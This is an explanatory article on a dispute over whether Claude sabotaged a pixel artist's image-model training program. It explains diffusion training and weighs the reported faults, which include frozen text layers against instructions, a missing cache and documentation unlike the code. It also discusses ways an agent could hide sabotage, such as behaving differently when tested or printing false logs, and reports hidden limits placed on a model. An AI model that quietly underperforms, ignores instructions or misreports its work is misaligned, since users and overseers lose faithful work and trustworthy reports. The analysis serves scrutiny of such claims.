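# Astropulse's pixel-art comparison and the claim that Claude sabotages machine-learning work

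## Astropulse, Retro Diffusion and how an image model is trained

On Thanksgiving night, 26 November 2026, a pixel artist who posts online as Astropulse accused Claude, Anthropic's AI model, of sabotaging his machine-learning work. He had compared two image models trained on his own art. According to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude sabotages AI research after viral claims* (2026), he built one with Claude and trained it for 24,000 steps, and built the other with Google's Gemini 4 Neon (Neon) and trained it for only 4,000. The second drew better sprites, the small figures and objects in a video game. Anthropic denies the charge. Edwin Wee Arbus of its communications team wrote that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work".

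Claude wrote the program that trained another model to draw the sprites. It drew none of them itself, and Ball points out in *AI Image Generation*, a guide from October 2026, that Claude doesn't generate images at all. The accusation concerns the training program, so judging it requires knowing roughly what such a program does.

### Astropulse and Retro Diffusion

Astropulse makes Retro Diffusion, a family of AI models that turn written descriptions into pixel art. He offers it through a website and as an extension for Aseprite, a drawing program popular with pixel artists. In *Retro Diffusion Pixel Art Generator*, he says the models were trained on licensed work by himself and other pixel artists, with their consent. He also calls the results "astronomically better than any competing model", though he is promoting his own product. Sanz, in *Retro Diffusion*, an interview published by the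 cloud company that runs the models, describes him as a professional pixel artist with more than seven years' experience and a small, self-funded business with tens of thousands of users. According to Retro Diffusion's *RD Plus*, the page for one of the current models, that model belongs to the third generation. Astropulse had therefore trained image models before he posted the comparison, and had some basis for expecting more from 24,000 training steps than he got.

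In the Sanz interview, the founder defines pixel art as "squares of consistent sizes with intentionally limited colors and placement", and image models have trouble with every part of that definition. *Image Diffusion Models Are Training-Free Pixel Art Generators If Constrained* (de Senneville and de Senneville, 2026) reports that when someone asks a general-purpose model for pixel art, the result usually looks right from a distance, but up close the "pixels" differ in size, have texture inside them, or use colours outside the palette. Shrinking the picture to a grid afterwards and changing each square to the nearest allowed colour enforces the rules, but tends to leave blurred outlines and noisy shading.

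Small size makes this worse. *Retro Diffusion Models*, a guide from another hosting company, Scenario, lists frames of 32 by 32 pixels for small animated sprites and 48 by 48 for walking characters. A 32-by-32 sprite has 1,024 pixels, so one wrong pixel is about a tenth of a percent of the picture, and it may well be the eye. In a 1,024-by-1,024 photograph, one wrong pixel is about a millionth of the picture, and nobody will see it.

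Training data is also a problem. Binninger and Sorkine-Hornung (2024) note in *SD-πXL* that large open collections of pixel art are scarce, and that common ways of enlarging a small collection (rotating the pictures, shifting their colours, blurring them) can damage pixel art. Rotating a sprite by ten degrees, for example, puts its squares out of line with the pixel grid. A programmer who copied a standard recipe for photographs could unintentionally spoil a pixel-art model this way.

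Sanz reports that Retro Diffusion deals with this by selecting its training pictures carefully and doing a good deal of repair on the output. A custom shrinking method works out the best colour for each square, and a further pass cuts the number of colours. The founder says his models still struggle to keep to a set number of colours without this help. A finished Retro Diffusion sprite is therefore partly the result of the clean-up code as well as the training.

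### How a text-to-image model is trained

In *sprite-gpt*, for example, gmmeyer trained a small public text-to-sprite model on a single graphics card, starting from 24,134 **captioned images** of emoji and game sprites. A caption is a short description, such as "a blue ghost sprite".

The model learns by cleaning up noise. The training program takes a picture, mixes random noise into it, and asks the model to work out what was mixed in. In the recipe that sprite-gpt uses, known as rectified flow, the mixture is

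x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

where x₀ is the clean picture, ε is the noise and t, between 0 and 1, sets how much noise goes in. The model has to predict ε − x₀. Take one pixel with a brightness of 0.8, a noise value of −0.4 and t = 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the right answer is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. If the model predicts −1.0, it is off by 0.2. The program squares that error, averages over all the pixels, and nudges the model's internal numbers so that the error would have been a little smaller. After enough of this, the model can start from pure noise and remove it bit by bit until a new picture appears.

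The image model receives each caption as a **text embedding**, a list of numbers such as (0.21, −0.70, 0.05, …). A separate model, the text encoder, produces these lists and gives similar captions similar numbers. As long as the encoder stays fixed, a given caption always produces the same list, so the program can compute it once and store it, which is called caching. For sprite-gpt's collection, that would take at most 24,134 runs of the encoder. Recomputing the embedding every time a picture is used would take more than 15 million runs and produce the same numbers. Skipping the cache wastes time, but on its own it doesn't make the pictures worse.

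**Text conditioning** is the part of the image model through which the embedding steers the picture. In sprite-gpt it consists of cross-attention layers, which let each region of the picture use the relevant parts of the caption. These layers normally learn along with the rest of the model, but a programmer can freeze them, leaving their numbers at their starting values. Frozen layers taken from a model that already connects words with pictures will still work to some extent, but layers frozen at random values can't learn anything about captions. The text encoder is a different component, and it's normal to keep it fixed while training the layers that use its output.

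Conditioning matters again when the finished model draws. Binninger and Sorkine-Hornung give the usual formula, under which the model makes one prediction with the caption and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = with caption + s × (with caption − without caption)

With predictions of 0.6 and 0.5 and a strength s of 3, the result is 0.6 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. If the model hasn't learned to use the conditioning, the two predictions are equal, so the bracket is zero and raising s has no effect.

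A **batch** is the group of pictures the model works through before the program corrects it, and one such round is a **training step**. The text version of sprite-gpt ran for 120,000 steps with batches of 128, which comes to 15.36 million picture views, or about 636 passes through the whole collection. A step count alone is a poor measure of how much training a model has had, because 1,000 steps with batches of 96 cover as many pictures as 6,000 steps with batches of 16.

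**Gradient accumulation** also makes the step count harder to interpret. Large batches need a lot of memory, and a graphics card may have room for only eight pictures at a time. The program can then process four groups of eight, add up the corrections, and change the model once, as it would for a batch of 32. With six groups, the batch is 48. If each group takes half a second, a step takes two seconds with four groups and three seconds with six, but the slower step covers more pictures. Some programs count a step whenever they change the model, and others count every small group. With four groups per change, a log that shows 24,000 steps could mean 24,000 changes to the model or 6,000.

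The last setting is **image resolution**. The sprite-gpt text model works at 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 pixels per picture. RD Plus trains at sizes up to 256 by 256, or 65,536 pixels, which is sixteen times as many. For pixel art, the exact size matters as much as the amount of computation. A 32-pixel sprite doubles evenly to 64, but a 48-pixel sprite doesn't. Stretching it to 64 either makes every third row and column twice as thick as its neighbours or blurs the edges, and the model then learns uneven squares from its training data.

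Many larger models also compress each picture before they work on it, and fine detail can get lost there. When de Senneville and de Senneville passed grids of randomly coloured blocks through Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a widely used image model, the compression damaged the smallest blocks. They got their best pixel art with blocks eight pixels wide. (The sprite-gpt model skips compression and works on the pixels directly.)

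Almost none of these settings will stop the program if set wrong. It still runs to the end and the measured error still goes down, but the pictures are worse than they should be or take longer to arrive.

### What the coding agent does

A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little supervision. In a project like this, the owner might give it a folder of captioned sprites and ask for a training program, with a few instructions about caching or which layers to train. The agent reads the existing files, writes code to load the pictures and train the model on them, tries a short run and fixes any errors. Then it starts the long run and reports back with a summary, perhaps with test results and sample images.

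The owner will often read little besides that report. According to Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, agents on long tasks now produce more code and make more decisions than people can check line by line. Reading every line would also use up most of the time the agent was meant to save.

A summary and a test can both look fine even when a setting is wrong. A test that only checks whether the program finishes, or whether the error falls, will pass with frozen conditioning layers. A summary may describe what the agent set out to do, while the code does something slightly different. Huxiu reports that this is a central complaint among Claude's accusers, who say the documentation was in order but the training code worked differently. The mismatch is worth knowing about whatever caused it, but careless programmers often leave out-of-date descriptions too.

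### The dispute, day by day

- **24 November 2026.** Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who had once worked for Anthropic as a contractor, wrote on X that Claude models try to sabotage AI research. MadRobot put the post's audience at nearly three million views.
- **26 November.** Astropulse posted his comparison on Thanksgiving night in the United States. X shows it under 27 November, which had already begun further east. By Huxiu's account he had doubted Schirano's post at first and then tried it for himself, so he knew what he was looking for when he compared the two models.
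- **27 November.** Jake Kozloski, founder of the matchmaking company Keeper.AI, accused Claude of secretly changing rules in his company's software.
- **27 November.** Arbus answered for Anthropic at length the same day, denying sabotage but admitting that the company had secretly limited some AI research on one model for two days in June.

### What "sabotage" would mean

Sabotage here means making work worse on purpose while appearing to do it properly. A mistake isn't sabotage, because nobody intended it. Nor is an open refusal, because the user knows about it and can take the job elsewhere. Early on, people confused refusal with sabotage. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) mentions a Reddit user who believed that Anthropic had engineered Claude to *refuse* to build anything that might compete with it. If true, that would be a restriction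 customers might resent, but it wouldn't be sabotage unless Claude hid it.

The posts also ran together three different claims about what had happened.

The most serious claim is that Anthropic trained Claude to spoil this kind of work. Because this claim is about a company's decisions, the best evidence for it would be training records, internal documents or testimony from staff. Bad code in one customer's project is weak evidence, since bad code has many other causes.

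A different claim is that Claude sabotages machine-learning work without anyone at Anthropic having wanted it to. Training can leave a model with habits its makers didn't plan, so this claim could be true even if Anthropic truthfully denied the first. Testing it would mean checking whether Claude does worse on AI research than on other work of equal difficulty, and whether it covers this up. Schirano's post doesn't distinguish between the two claims. He complains about how the models behave, then says he wants Anthropic "held accountable", which would be fair whether the behavior was deliberate or a defect.

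Another claim is that Claude made mistakes, which Anthropic grants. Arbus wrote that Claude "sometimes makes mistakes" and that other agents might find them, "but this isn't sabotage". Anyone with the code and the original instructions can check for mistakes without knowing the motives. A disappointing set of sprites supports this claim more directly than it supports the others, but only after someone has ruled out more ordinary explanations, such as a smaller batch or a different way of counting steps.

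## What the side-by-side grids show

Astropulse's post showed two grids of sprites side by side. MadRobot, which links to the post, and Huxiu both report 24,000 steps for the Claude build and 4,000 for the Neon build.

*Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Astropulse as calling the behaviour "very very real" and says he had reproduced it on his own training run. He thought he had reproduced what Schirano had claimed two days earlier. He initially doubted that claim, so he had little reason to stage a bad result, but his doubt doesn't make the comparison any better controlled.

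Faisal's account differs from the others in crediting the post to "Jacob" and in describing a comparison of Claude's "learning curve" with Neon's. A learning curve is a graph of a model's error against its training steps, not a grid of pictures. But the step counts match, so this is almost certainly the same post, and Faisal is probably using the phrase loosely. Pictures are the better evidence here because anyone can compare two sprites by eye, while learning curves aren't comparable if the two training programs measure error differently.

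None of the three outlets names the version of Claude, and the current models don't all have the same skills. In *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026), Arbus says that Anthropic limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training, "like kernel work" (writing small programs that make a graphics chip do one operation quickly), which left it about as capable there as Opus 5.5. Faisal says that the design of large language models is also limited, and that Anthropic openly hands some requests in this area to the older Opus 5. So "Claude" could mean a model with a disclosed limit, a model without one, or more than one model over the course of a project.

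The disclosed limit is a poor explanation for bad sprites. A program that trains a small image model needs neither custom kernels nor a new language-model design, and Anthropic says that other research wasn't affected. Such a limit may also affect related skills, but the grids can't show that, especially without a version number.

### How much training each model had

The Claude build lost the comparison even though it trained for 24,000 steps and the other trained for 4,000. That is six times as much training only if both programs counted steps the same way.

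Huxiu reports that an audit of the Claude program's code found gradient accumulation running four to six times per training step. The three cases below are hypothetical, and their batch sizes are invented. They assume that the Claude program processed eight pictures at a time and added up the gradients from six such groups before each update to the model. All three cases would produce the same headline figures of 24,000 against 4,000.

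| Hypothetical case | Claude run | Neon run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's log counts every small group; Neon uses batches of 48 | 4,000 updates, 192,000 picture views | 4,000 updates, 192,000 picture views | Equal training |
| Claude's log counts updates; Neon uses batches of 48 | 24,000 updates, 1,152,000 picture views | 4,000 updates, 192,000 picture views | Claude build had six times as much |
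| Claude's log counts every small group; Neon uses batches of 256 | 4,000 updates, 192,000 picture views | 4,000 updates, 1,024,000 picture views | Neon build saw over five times as many pictures |

In the first case, the result is no longer surprising, because the two models had the same amount of training and one turned out better. In the second, the post is as damning as it looks, at least about the quality of the code.

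Huxiu's wording suggests the second case, because it puts the accumulation inside each training step, which would make a step a full update. But Huxiu is paraphrasing an audit in Chinese, and it doesn't include the line of code that increments the counter. Neither Huxiu nor the other two outlets gives a batch size for either run. The available evidence slightly favours Astropulse but doesn't settle the question.

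Even a fair count of updates can mislead if only one run had finished. Training programs commonly make large corrections early and smaller ones towards the end, and the pictures often get noticeably cleaner then. A run planned for 4,000 steps has completed that final stage by step 4,000, while a run planned for 100,000 is still making large corrections at step 24,000. The published accounts also don't say how long either run was meant to last.

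### What else may have differed

Astropulse may be responsible for some differences between the builds, and the agents for others. The comparison is unfair to Claude if he gave Neon better pictures to work with. But if he gave both agents the same pictures and Claude's program spoiled them while loading them, the fault is Claude's and he is right to count it. To tell which differences came from him and which from the agents, a reader would need his instructions to both agents, which the three outlets don't reproduce.

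MadRobot says both models were trained on his own work, but they may not have been trained on the same images. He has years of art to choose from, and he may have tidied the collection between the two builds. The captions could have changed too. If a ghost, a bat and a slime are all captioned "enemy sprite", a model can't learn to draw a ghost on request, and an afternoon spent rewriting captions might improve the results more than thousands of extra training steps.

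**Architecture and size.** The outlets don't report either model's design or size. Design alone can produce a gap larger than sixfold. In *Pyramid-JiT*, Chopra and Chopra (2026) describe a new text-to-image design from their company, Linum. It matched the final quality of the company's previous image model after training on 11.3 times fewer pictures. They measured quality by comparing 30,000 generated pictures with 30,000 real ones, on a scale where lower is better. The old model finished at 79.9 and the new one reached 27.9, while a second set of real pictures scored 25.4.

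Sprites from those two models, placed side by side and labeled with their training, would look much like Astropulse's post, although nobody had sabotaged the older model. The parallel is imperfect because Linum put a good deal of research into the new design, while two agents working from the same brief would probably produce programs that were more alike. The account also comes from Linum, which is describing its own product. Still, it is enough to show that a model with far less training can do better for ordinary reasons. The size of the advantage also depends on the measure. The older model used 4.3 times as many graphics-card hours as the new one, which worked on four times as many pixels.

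Training can start from random numbers or from an existing model that already draws well, and starting from an existing model takes far fewer steps. Huxiu reports that Astropulse had told Claude not to freeze the text conditioning. That instruction makes most sense if those layers were already trained, so the Claude build may have started from an existing model. The Neon build may have started from the same model, a better one, or even the one the Claude program had already trained. In that last case, its 4,000 steps would come on top of the other 24,000. There is no report that this happened, but a step count wouldn't reveal it.

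**Hardware** matters least for the pictures. A faster graphics card finishes the same steps sooner but doesn't improve the sprites, though a card with more memory allows larger batches. Hardware matters more for Astropulse's separate complaint that Claude's code ran slowly.

**Prompts, seeds and settings.** A random seed fixes the noise from which a model starts drawing, so the same model with the same prompt and seed will normally draw the same sprite again. A shared seed means less between two different models, because each turns the same noise into something else. Its main use is to stop people from choosing flattering pictures, since anyone who announces the seeds in advance has to show whatever comes out. The pictures also depend on how strongly the caption influences the model and on any clean-up afterwards. A grid that had gone through Retro Diffusion's repair code would look better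 than one that hadn't, even if the same model had drawn both. The published accounts don't cover any of this.

The grids also don't show whether Astropulse used the first sprites that came out or picked them. Suppose a model draws a good sprite one time in five. A grid of sixteen unpicked sprites would contain about three good ones. If someone drew five candidates for each square and kept the best, each square would have a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of holding a good sprite, and the grid would contain about eleven. Honest people often do this without much thought when they show work they like. It would mislead only if he picked from one model and not the other, or picked the best results from one and typical results from the other.

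Second attempts at software are often better than first ones, whoever makes them, so the Neon build may have benefited if it came second. Astropulse would have known by then which captions failed and which settings to insist on, and Neon may have been able to read Claude's program before writing its own.

The dates don't establish the order in which Astropulse built the two models. About two days passed between Schirano's post and the grids. At 7.2 seconds a step, 24,000 steps take exactly 48 hours, and a small sprite model can train faster than that. Astropulse could therefore have built both models for the test. He could also have compared an older Claude project with a new one from Neon, which would fit Faisal's phrase about "his own training run" at least as well. The coverage doesn't mention whether Claude also got a second attempt.

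### From worse pictures to sabotage

Even if all of these conditions matched, the grids would show only that Neon had written the better program on this occasion. Sabotage requires that Claude made the work worse on purpose and pretended otherwise to Astropulse, and the grids would not show either. He needed the code for that part of the argument, and the faults he listed in it are stronger evidence than the pictures.

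A coding agent that gets the same request twice will usually write two different programs, and one may be much worse than the other. A single build from each agent therefore can't show whether a poor result is typical of that agent.

His result was also more likely to be made public because Claude did badly. Schirano's post was already widely read, and Huxiu describes developers coming forward with similar experiences. Imagine that 200 people compared the two agents after reading it, and that each agent independently fails at one build in ten. The chance that Claude fails while Neon succeeds is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, so about 18 people would see Claude lose badly. About 18 others would see Neon lose badly, but they would have much less reason to post about it in a thread accusing Claude. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows how many people tried, but striking comparisons would turn up even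 if the two agents were equally reliable. The post's score of more than 660 points on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, reflects how much attention it got and doesn't make the sample larger.

The pictures also offer a weak argument against sabotage. An agent trying to spoil the work without getting caught would do better to make the sprites only slightly worse, because a model that visibly loses to a rival listed with a sixth as many steps is likely to be inspected, as this one was. But the weakness may only have been obvious because Astropulse had a second grid to compare with the first. Image models are bad at pixel art anyway, so a developer with only the Claude build might have put the poor results down to a hard problem and carried on training without suspecting sabotage.

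The grids support the conclusion that one build did much worse than another on the same person's project. Astropulse's experience gives his opinion of the sprites some weight, even though he knew which agent had built which model. If the steps mean what they appear to mean, an unlucky seed is an unlikely explanation. Something was probably wrong with the Claude build or the conditions he gave it, and he had good reason to look at the code.

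Astropulse holds most of the evidence that could narrow down the possible explanations. The training program would show what its counter counts, and the logs should show the batch sizes and the planned length of each run. The saved copies of the models, called checkpoints, would let other people generate new grids from their own prompts. MadRobot, Huxiu and Faisal, all writing on 28 or 29 November, mention no release of code, logs or checkpoints, and no correction. In his follow-up post, Astropulse instead extended the accusation to his other projects.

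Faisal wrote that neither side had produced the evidence that would settle a case, meaning the response from Anthropic's servers. For the sprites, those responses might show which Claude model wrote the program and whether Opus 5 took over any requests, but they wouldn't show whether both pixel-art models had learned from the same captions. Astropulse says he will stop using Anthropic's models "until this is provably resolved", but Anthropic can't check his comparison without the files from both builds.

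## The faults reported in the training code

Astropulse listed five faults in the program Claude wrote for him. He said that it froze the text conditioning after he had told Claude not to, recomputed the text embeddings at every step although he had asked for a cache, and repeated gradient-accumulation work four to six times per step. He also said that it trained on too few high-resolution pictures and didn't match the documentation Claude had written for it.

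Huxiu's Chinese paraphrase is the fullest published version of the list. It includes the freezing, the missing cache and the accumulation. It presents the complaint about documentation as a general one made by Claude's accusers, and it omits the high-resolution pictures. Neon found the faults, so the list's accuracy depends on Neon's reading of the code. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) wrote on 27 November that he had not yet seen anyone in the wider dispute release full traces, the complete records of what an agent did.

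If the list is accurate, the faults would have had quite different effects.

| Reported fault | What the program should do | Slower training? | Worse pictures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text conditioning frozen | Train the layers that use the captions | No, slightly faster | Yes |
| Embeddings not cached | Compute each caption's embedding once and store it | Yes | No |
| Accumulation work repeated | Process each group of pictures once per update | Yes, if the work was redundant | Usually not |
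| Too few high-resolution pictures | Use each size in the intended proportion | No, faster | Yes, at larger sizes |
| Documentation unlike the code | Describe what the program does | No | No, but it hides other faults |

Only the freezing and the shortage of large pictures could explain why the Claude build drew worse sprites, and Huxiu mentions only the freezing. The missing cache and the repeated work would explain why training was slow.

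### Frozen text conditioning

After each batch, the training program corrects every trainable number w in the model:

new w = w − η·g

Here g measures how the error changes with w, and η (the learning rate) sets the size of the correction. If w is 0.500, g is 2 and η is 0.01, the new value is 0.480. A frozen number stays at 0.500 whatever g is.

In PyTorch, the software library behind most image models, a programmer can freeze a group of layers with one line of code. A programmer can also freeze them accidentally by leaving them off the list given to the optimizer, the routine that adjusts the layers during training. Neither causes an error message.

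If the frozen layers came from a model that could already generate images from captions, they would still work, but they couldn't adapt to the terms in Astropulse's own captions, such as the name of a particular animation pose. Some designs start the output of these layers at zero, so that captions have no influence at first and gain it gradually. Freezing the layers at zero would be much worse, because the captions would never affect the picture, and "a blue ghost" and "a red slime" would produce the same sprite from the same seed.

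The rest of the model keeps learning from the pictures, so the most direct symptom is a decent sprite of the wrong subject. Sprites can also come out bland, because the guidance formula has less of the caption's influence to amplify. To connect this fault to the grids, it would help to know the prompts and whether the bad sprites were badly drawn or just off topic.

This is the easiest fault on the list to confirm. Anyone with two checkpoints from the run could compare the layers in question. If they are identical at step 1,000 and step 24,000, the program froze them. The comparison takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on any AI model's assessment of the code.

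An agent might freeze layers for ordinary reasons, such as saving memory. For each number being trained, a common optimizer called Adam stores two running averages, and the program also has to store the correction to that number. At four bytes each, these take 12 bytes, so freezing layers with 100 million numbers saves about 1.2 gigabytes. An agent whose program has just crashed for lack of memory may well try this. But given an explicit instruction not to freeze layers, it should have looked for another fix or told Astropulse about the problem.

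### The missing cache

Claude's program reportedly ran the text encoder again at every step instead of looking up stored embeddings.

To estimate the time lost, suppose the collection has 24,000 captions and the program processes six groups of eight pictures per step for 24,000 steps. The timings are invented, with the encoder taking 0.1 seconds per group and everything else taking 0.4 seconds.

- Encoder, without a cache: 24,000 × 6 × 0.1 = 14,400 seconds, or 4 hours
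- Encoder, with a cache: 24,000 ÷ 8 × 0.1 = 300 seconds, or 5 minutes
- Everything else: 24,000 × 6 × 0.4 = 57,600 seconds, or 16 hours

The run takes 20 hours instead of just over 16 and produces the same sprites. On a graphics card rented at two dollars an hour, the mistake costs about eight dollars. It could cost far more if the encoder were large and the sprite model small, since the encoder might then take longer to run than the model being trained.

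Recomputing the embeddings is sometimes right, because some programs vary the captions during training, for instance by dropping a few words at random, and each new wording needs a new embedding. But Astropulse had asked for a cache, and an agent with a reason not to build one should have explained why.

### Whether the two instructions fit together

Cached caption embeddings are correct only while the text encoder stays fixed. If training changes the encoder, the first number in a caption's embedding might go from 0.21 to 0.26 after a thousand steps, and the stored 0.21 would be out of date.

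The instruction not to freeze the text conditioning is compatible with caching only if "text conditioning" means the layers inside the image model that use the embeddings. Astropulse, who had trained image models before, probably meant those layers. But people also use the phrase loosely for everything that handles text, including the encoder, and in that sense no program could do both things he asked for.

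An agent that read it that way and didn't ask had two sensible options. It could keep the encoder fixed and cache its output, breaking the instruction about freezing, or train the encoder and recompute the embeddings as it changed, breaking the instruction about caching. Claude's program reportedly froze the conditioning and also recomputed the embeddings. This combined the drawbacks of both options, and ambiguity is a poor excuse for making both faults together, although it can excuse either one alone.

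Careless edits could still have produced both faults. Claude might have planned to train the encoder and so written the program to recompute embeddings. When the program ran out of memory, Claude might then have frozen everything to do with text and never added the cache. The order of the edits would show whether something like this happened.

The same phrase could have confused the auditor. If Neon saw that the encoder was fixed, as it usually is, and reported that Claude had frozen the "text conditioning", the most serious item on the list would be a false alarm. Comparing the right layers across checkpoints would settle this too.

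### The repeated accumulation work

This is the hardest complaint to interpret, because gradient accumulation is meant to repeat an operation several times per step, and four to six times would be normal. *trainer v4 testing*, a public script for training a small image model, uses a batch size of 8 and an accumulation of 4. If Claude's program accumulated over four to six groups in the same way, there was no fault, and Neon or Astropulse misread a standard setting.

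The range is a small hint in that direction. A program might process small sprites in groups of twelve and larger ones, which take up more memory, in groups of eight. To reach 48 pictures per update, it would need four groups of small sprites or six groups of larger ones. But Huxiu says the repetition made the whole run longer. That could be true, although Huxiu's paraphrase may have lost a detail.

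The complaint may be about the embeddings. Without a cache, each of the six groups needs its own call to the encoder, so an auditor would count six calls per step. In that case, two entries on the list describe the same mistake, and the example's four hours of encoding already include it. A worse version of the mistake would encode all 48 captions again for every group and use only eight each time. If encoding time grows in proportion, encoding takes 24 hours instead of 4, and the whole run takes 40 hours.

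Or the program may have processed the same pictures several times within a step. With six groups, the correction should be the average

G = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₆) ÷ 6

where each g comes from different pictures. If all six groups contain the same pictures with the same noise, the six values are equal and G is just g₁, so the program has done six times the work for nothing. With fresh noise each time the repeats are worth something, though less than the same number of new pictures.

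An accumulation error can also affect the model. If the program adds up the six values but doesn't divide by six, G is six times too large. With the simple correction rule, each change to the model would also be six times too large, which could easily ruin training. Adam mostly cancels the error because it divides the average correction by its typical size, and both are too large by the same factor. Huxiu doesn't report this error, and Astropulse's complaint was about repetition.

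### Too few high-resolution pictures

A model that generates pictures at several sizes needs training pictures at each size. Training programs usually sort the pictures by size, because all the pictures in a batch must have the same dimensions, and then choose how often to use each size. If large pictures are rarely used, the model may do well at 32 by 32 pixels and badly at 256 by 256.

This can happen without anyone choosing it, because many programs discard incomplete groups. For example, a collection might have 240 large pictures in 40 different sizes, six of each. If each group needs eight pictures of the same size, no size fills a group, and the program never trains the model on any of the 240. The program would still count them when it reported the size of the collection at the start.

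Leaving out large pictures also speeds up training and saves memory. An agent might do it for those reasons rather than as sabotage, but it would still need to tell the owner.

Whether the training set had too few large pictures is a matter of judgment, unlike whether layers were frozen. It also depends on what Astropulse supplied. If most of his collection was small sprites, the agent could reasonably have used it as it was, though a good one might have warned him. If the sprites in the grids were also small, a lack of large training pictures would do little to explain why they looked bad.

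### Documentation, and tests that passed

The mismatch between documentation and code is the most important fault for the charge of sabotage, because it bears on whether Claude misled Astropulse or only did poor work for him. It doesn't slow training or change the images.

Suppose Claude correctly wrote at the start that the caption layers would be trained. Two hours later the program ran out of memory, and Claude froze the layers to get it running again but didn't update the description. An owner who checked the settings file could also be misled. It might contain the line "freeze text conditioning: no", just as he had asked, even though the program never reads that line.

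It would be much worse if Claude froze the layers first and then wrote that they were training. The dates of the edits and the agent's log would show whether this happened, but Huxiu's account includes neither.

Astropulse also remarked that the tests had passed and that everything looked good. Most tests of a training program check that it loads pictures, runs a few steps, saves a checkpoint and reduces the error, and such tests can miss all five faults.

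Even a falling error is weak evidence that the model is using the captions. When a training picture has only a little noise, the sprite is still recognizable as a ghost, so the caption adds little. The caption helps most when the picture is nearly all noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the caption matters only in the noisiest fifth of the examples, and that ignoring it raises the error there by 10%. If the error is otherwise similar at every noise level, the average rises by 2%, so a curve that should have ended at 0.100 ends at 0.102, a difference too small to notice on a graph.

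A better test takes a single training step and checks that the numbers in the caption layers have changed. Another counts calls to the text encoder; the calls should stop once the cache is full. A third draws a thousand groups and counts the pictures of each size. Owners can also look at samples during the run, and the settings in *trainer v4 testing* include one for drawing them every 781 steps.

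An agent that writes both a program and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into both. If Claude took "text conditioning" to mean the encoder, it might have tested whether the encoder behaved as planned and never looked at the layers Astropulse cared about.

People also cause silent faults in their own models by accident. *Audio repair at step 33500*, a comparison page for a model that edits video and its sound, describes a mistake in the settings that convert sound into numbers. Two software libraries use different conventions for the conversion, and using the wrong one made every audio target 122 times too strong. Retraining on corrected data recovered the sound but weakened the model's video edits by about 40%. Checking the audio data's dimensions would not have caught the mistake, because it did not change them.

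Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a fault in Muon, an optimizer that developers use to train models. Tilde Research found that some of a model's neurons (its small computing units) got such tiny corrections early in training that they never recovered. By step 500, more than a quarter of the neurons were effectively dead. A developer could have used Muon exactly as instructed and still ended up with a damaged model.

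These two cases make it unsurprising that the tests passed and the model was bad. They don't explain the broken instructions, because neither case involves an agent ignoring its owner's instructions.

### What would point to intent

Pearl compares the new complaints with the hidden limits that Anthropic placed on Fable 5 in June, and concludes that the difference seems to be intent. Anthropic had described those limits in the model's system card, so nobody had to infer intent from bad code. Astropulse has no such document and has to argue from the code itself.

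Concealment would be the strongest sign of sabotage. For example, the program might train the caption layers during a short test and freeze them once a long run began, or it might print "caption layers: training" in the log while holding them fixed. Code that changes the program's behaviour only when someone is checking has almost no legitimate use. Changing it after a certain number of steps is often legitimate, since many programs freeze some layers at the start and release them later. Astropulse's list contains no examples of concealment. The faults he found were visible to anyone reading the code, and an outdated description would not have been enough to hide them.

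He alleges something close to **a false report**. The mismatch between the code and its documentation is a false report if Claude knew about it when it wrote the description, and carelessness if the code changed later.

**A pattern that serves a goal** is harder to judge. All of the faults would suit someone who wanted to hold back Astropulse's model, since each makes it slower or worse or hides a problem. But an auditor looking for sabotage will mostly list harmful departures from the instructions, while a fair count would also include harmless and helpful ones. In Breunig's own experience, Claude changed many things he hadn't asked it to, which would give an auditor plenty of departures to choose from.

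The five faults probably aren't independent, so their number doesn't rule out an accident. A shortage of memory could lead an agent to freeze layers, split batches into more groups and avoid large pictures. If the agent made these changes late, the documentation would be wrong as well. A memory shortage explains the missing cache less well, because keeping the text encoder running uses memory that a cache would free. Haste could explain it, since calling the encoder inside the training loop is the easiest way to write the program.

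How much the mismatch should raise a reader's suspicion of sabotage depends on how likely the reader thought sabotage was beforehand. Suppose a saboteur would leave false documentation nine times in ten, and an honest but careless agent three times in ten. Finding it then triples the odds of sabotage. A reader who began at 1% would end at about 3%, while one who began at 50% would end at 75%. These numbers are invented, but they help explain why people can look at the same list of faults and reach such different conclusions. Breunig thinks the June episode destroyed trust in Anthropic among people working at the leading edge of AI, and those people would start from a higher probability.

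Clean code wouldn't rule out sabotage either. The June system card described methods such as altering a user's prompt or steering the model's internal activity. These act on the model that writes the code, so the user might receive a weaker program that looks like an ordinary bad one.

### The earlier, smaller model

Astropulse also said that an earlier, smaller image model had none of these faults. If Claude could write a correct training program for that model, it evidently knew how to cache embeddings and train caption layers, which makes ignorance a weak explanation for the later failures.

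On the suspicious reading, Claude leaves toy projects alone and interferes once a model is good enough to be valuable, as it would if it were sabotaging competitors.

The innocent explanation is that a small model gives an agent fewer chances to make mistakes. If the model fits easily in the graphics card's memory, the agent doesn't need to freeze layers or split batches. If it draws at only one size, the training examples don't have to be spread across several sizes, which could leave some with too few. The job is also shorter, so the owner's early instructions are less likely to be buried under hours of code and error messages.

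The limits Anthropic has disclosed for Fable 5.2 don't fit the claim of sabotage well. In the launch post, which Breunig quotes, the company said that traditional machine learning research was unaffected, which would cover both of Astropulse's models, whatever their size. Someone who distrusts Anthropic won't give that statement much weight. If an older Claude wrote the smaller model's program, the contrast might also reflect a change between versions.

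If Neon audited the earlier program with the same question and found nothing, that would be a useful control, because it would show that Neon doesn't find sabotage in everything Claude writes. But if he believes the program was clean only because he remembers the model coming out well, it may have had the same missing cache, which he would have had little reason to notice in a short run.

He could test the two explanations by giving one version of Claude the larger job again, with the same instructions, on a card with far more memory than the job needs. If the faults disappear, the memory shortage was probably to blame. If they recur over several attempts while the small job stays clean, a memory shortage doesn't explain them, and the case for sabotage becomes much stronger.

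## Neon's audits and Claude's admissions
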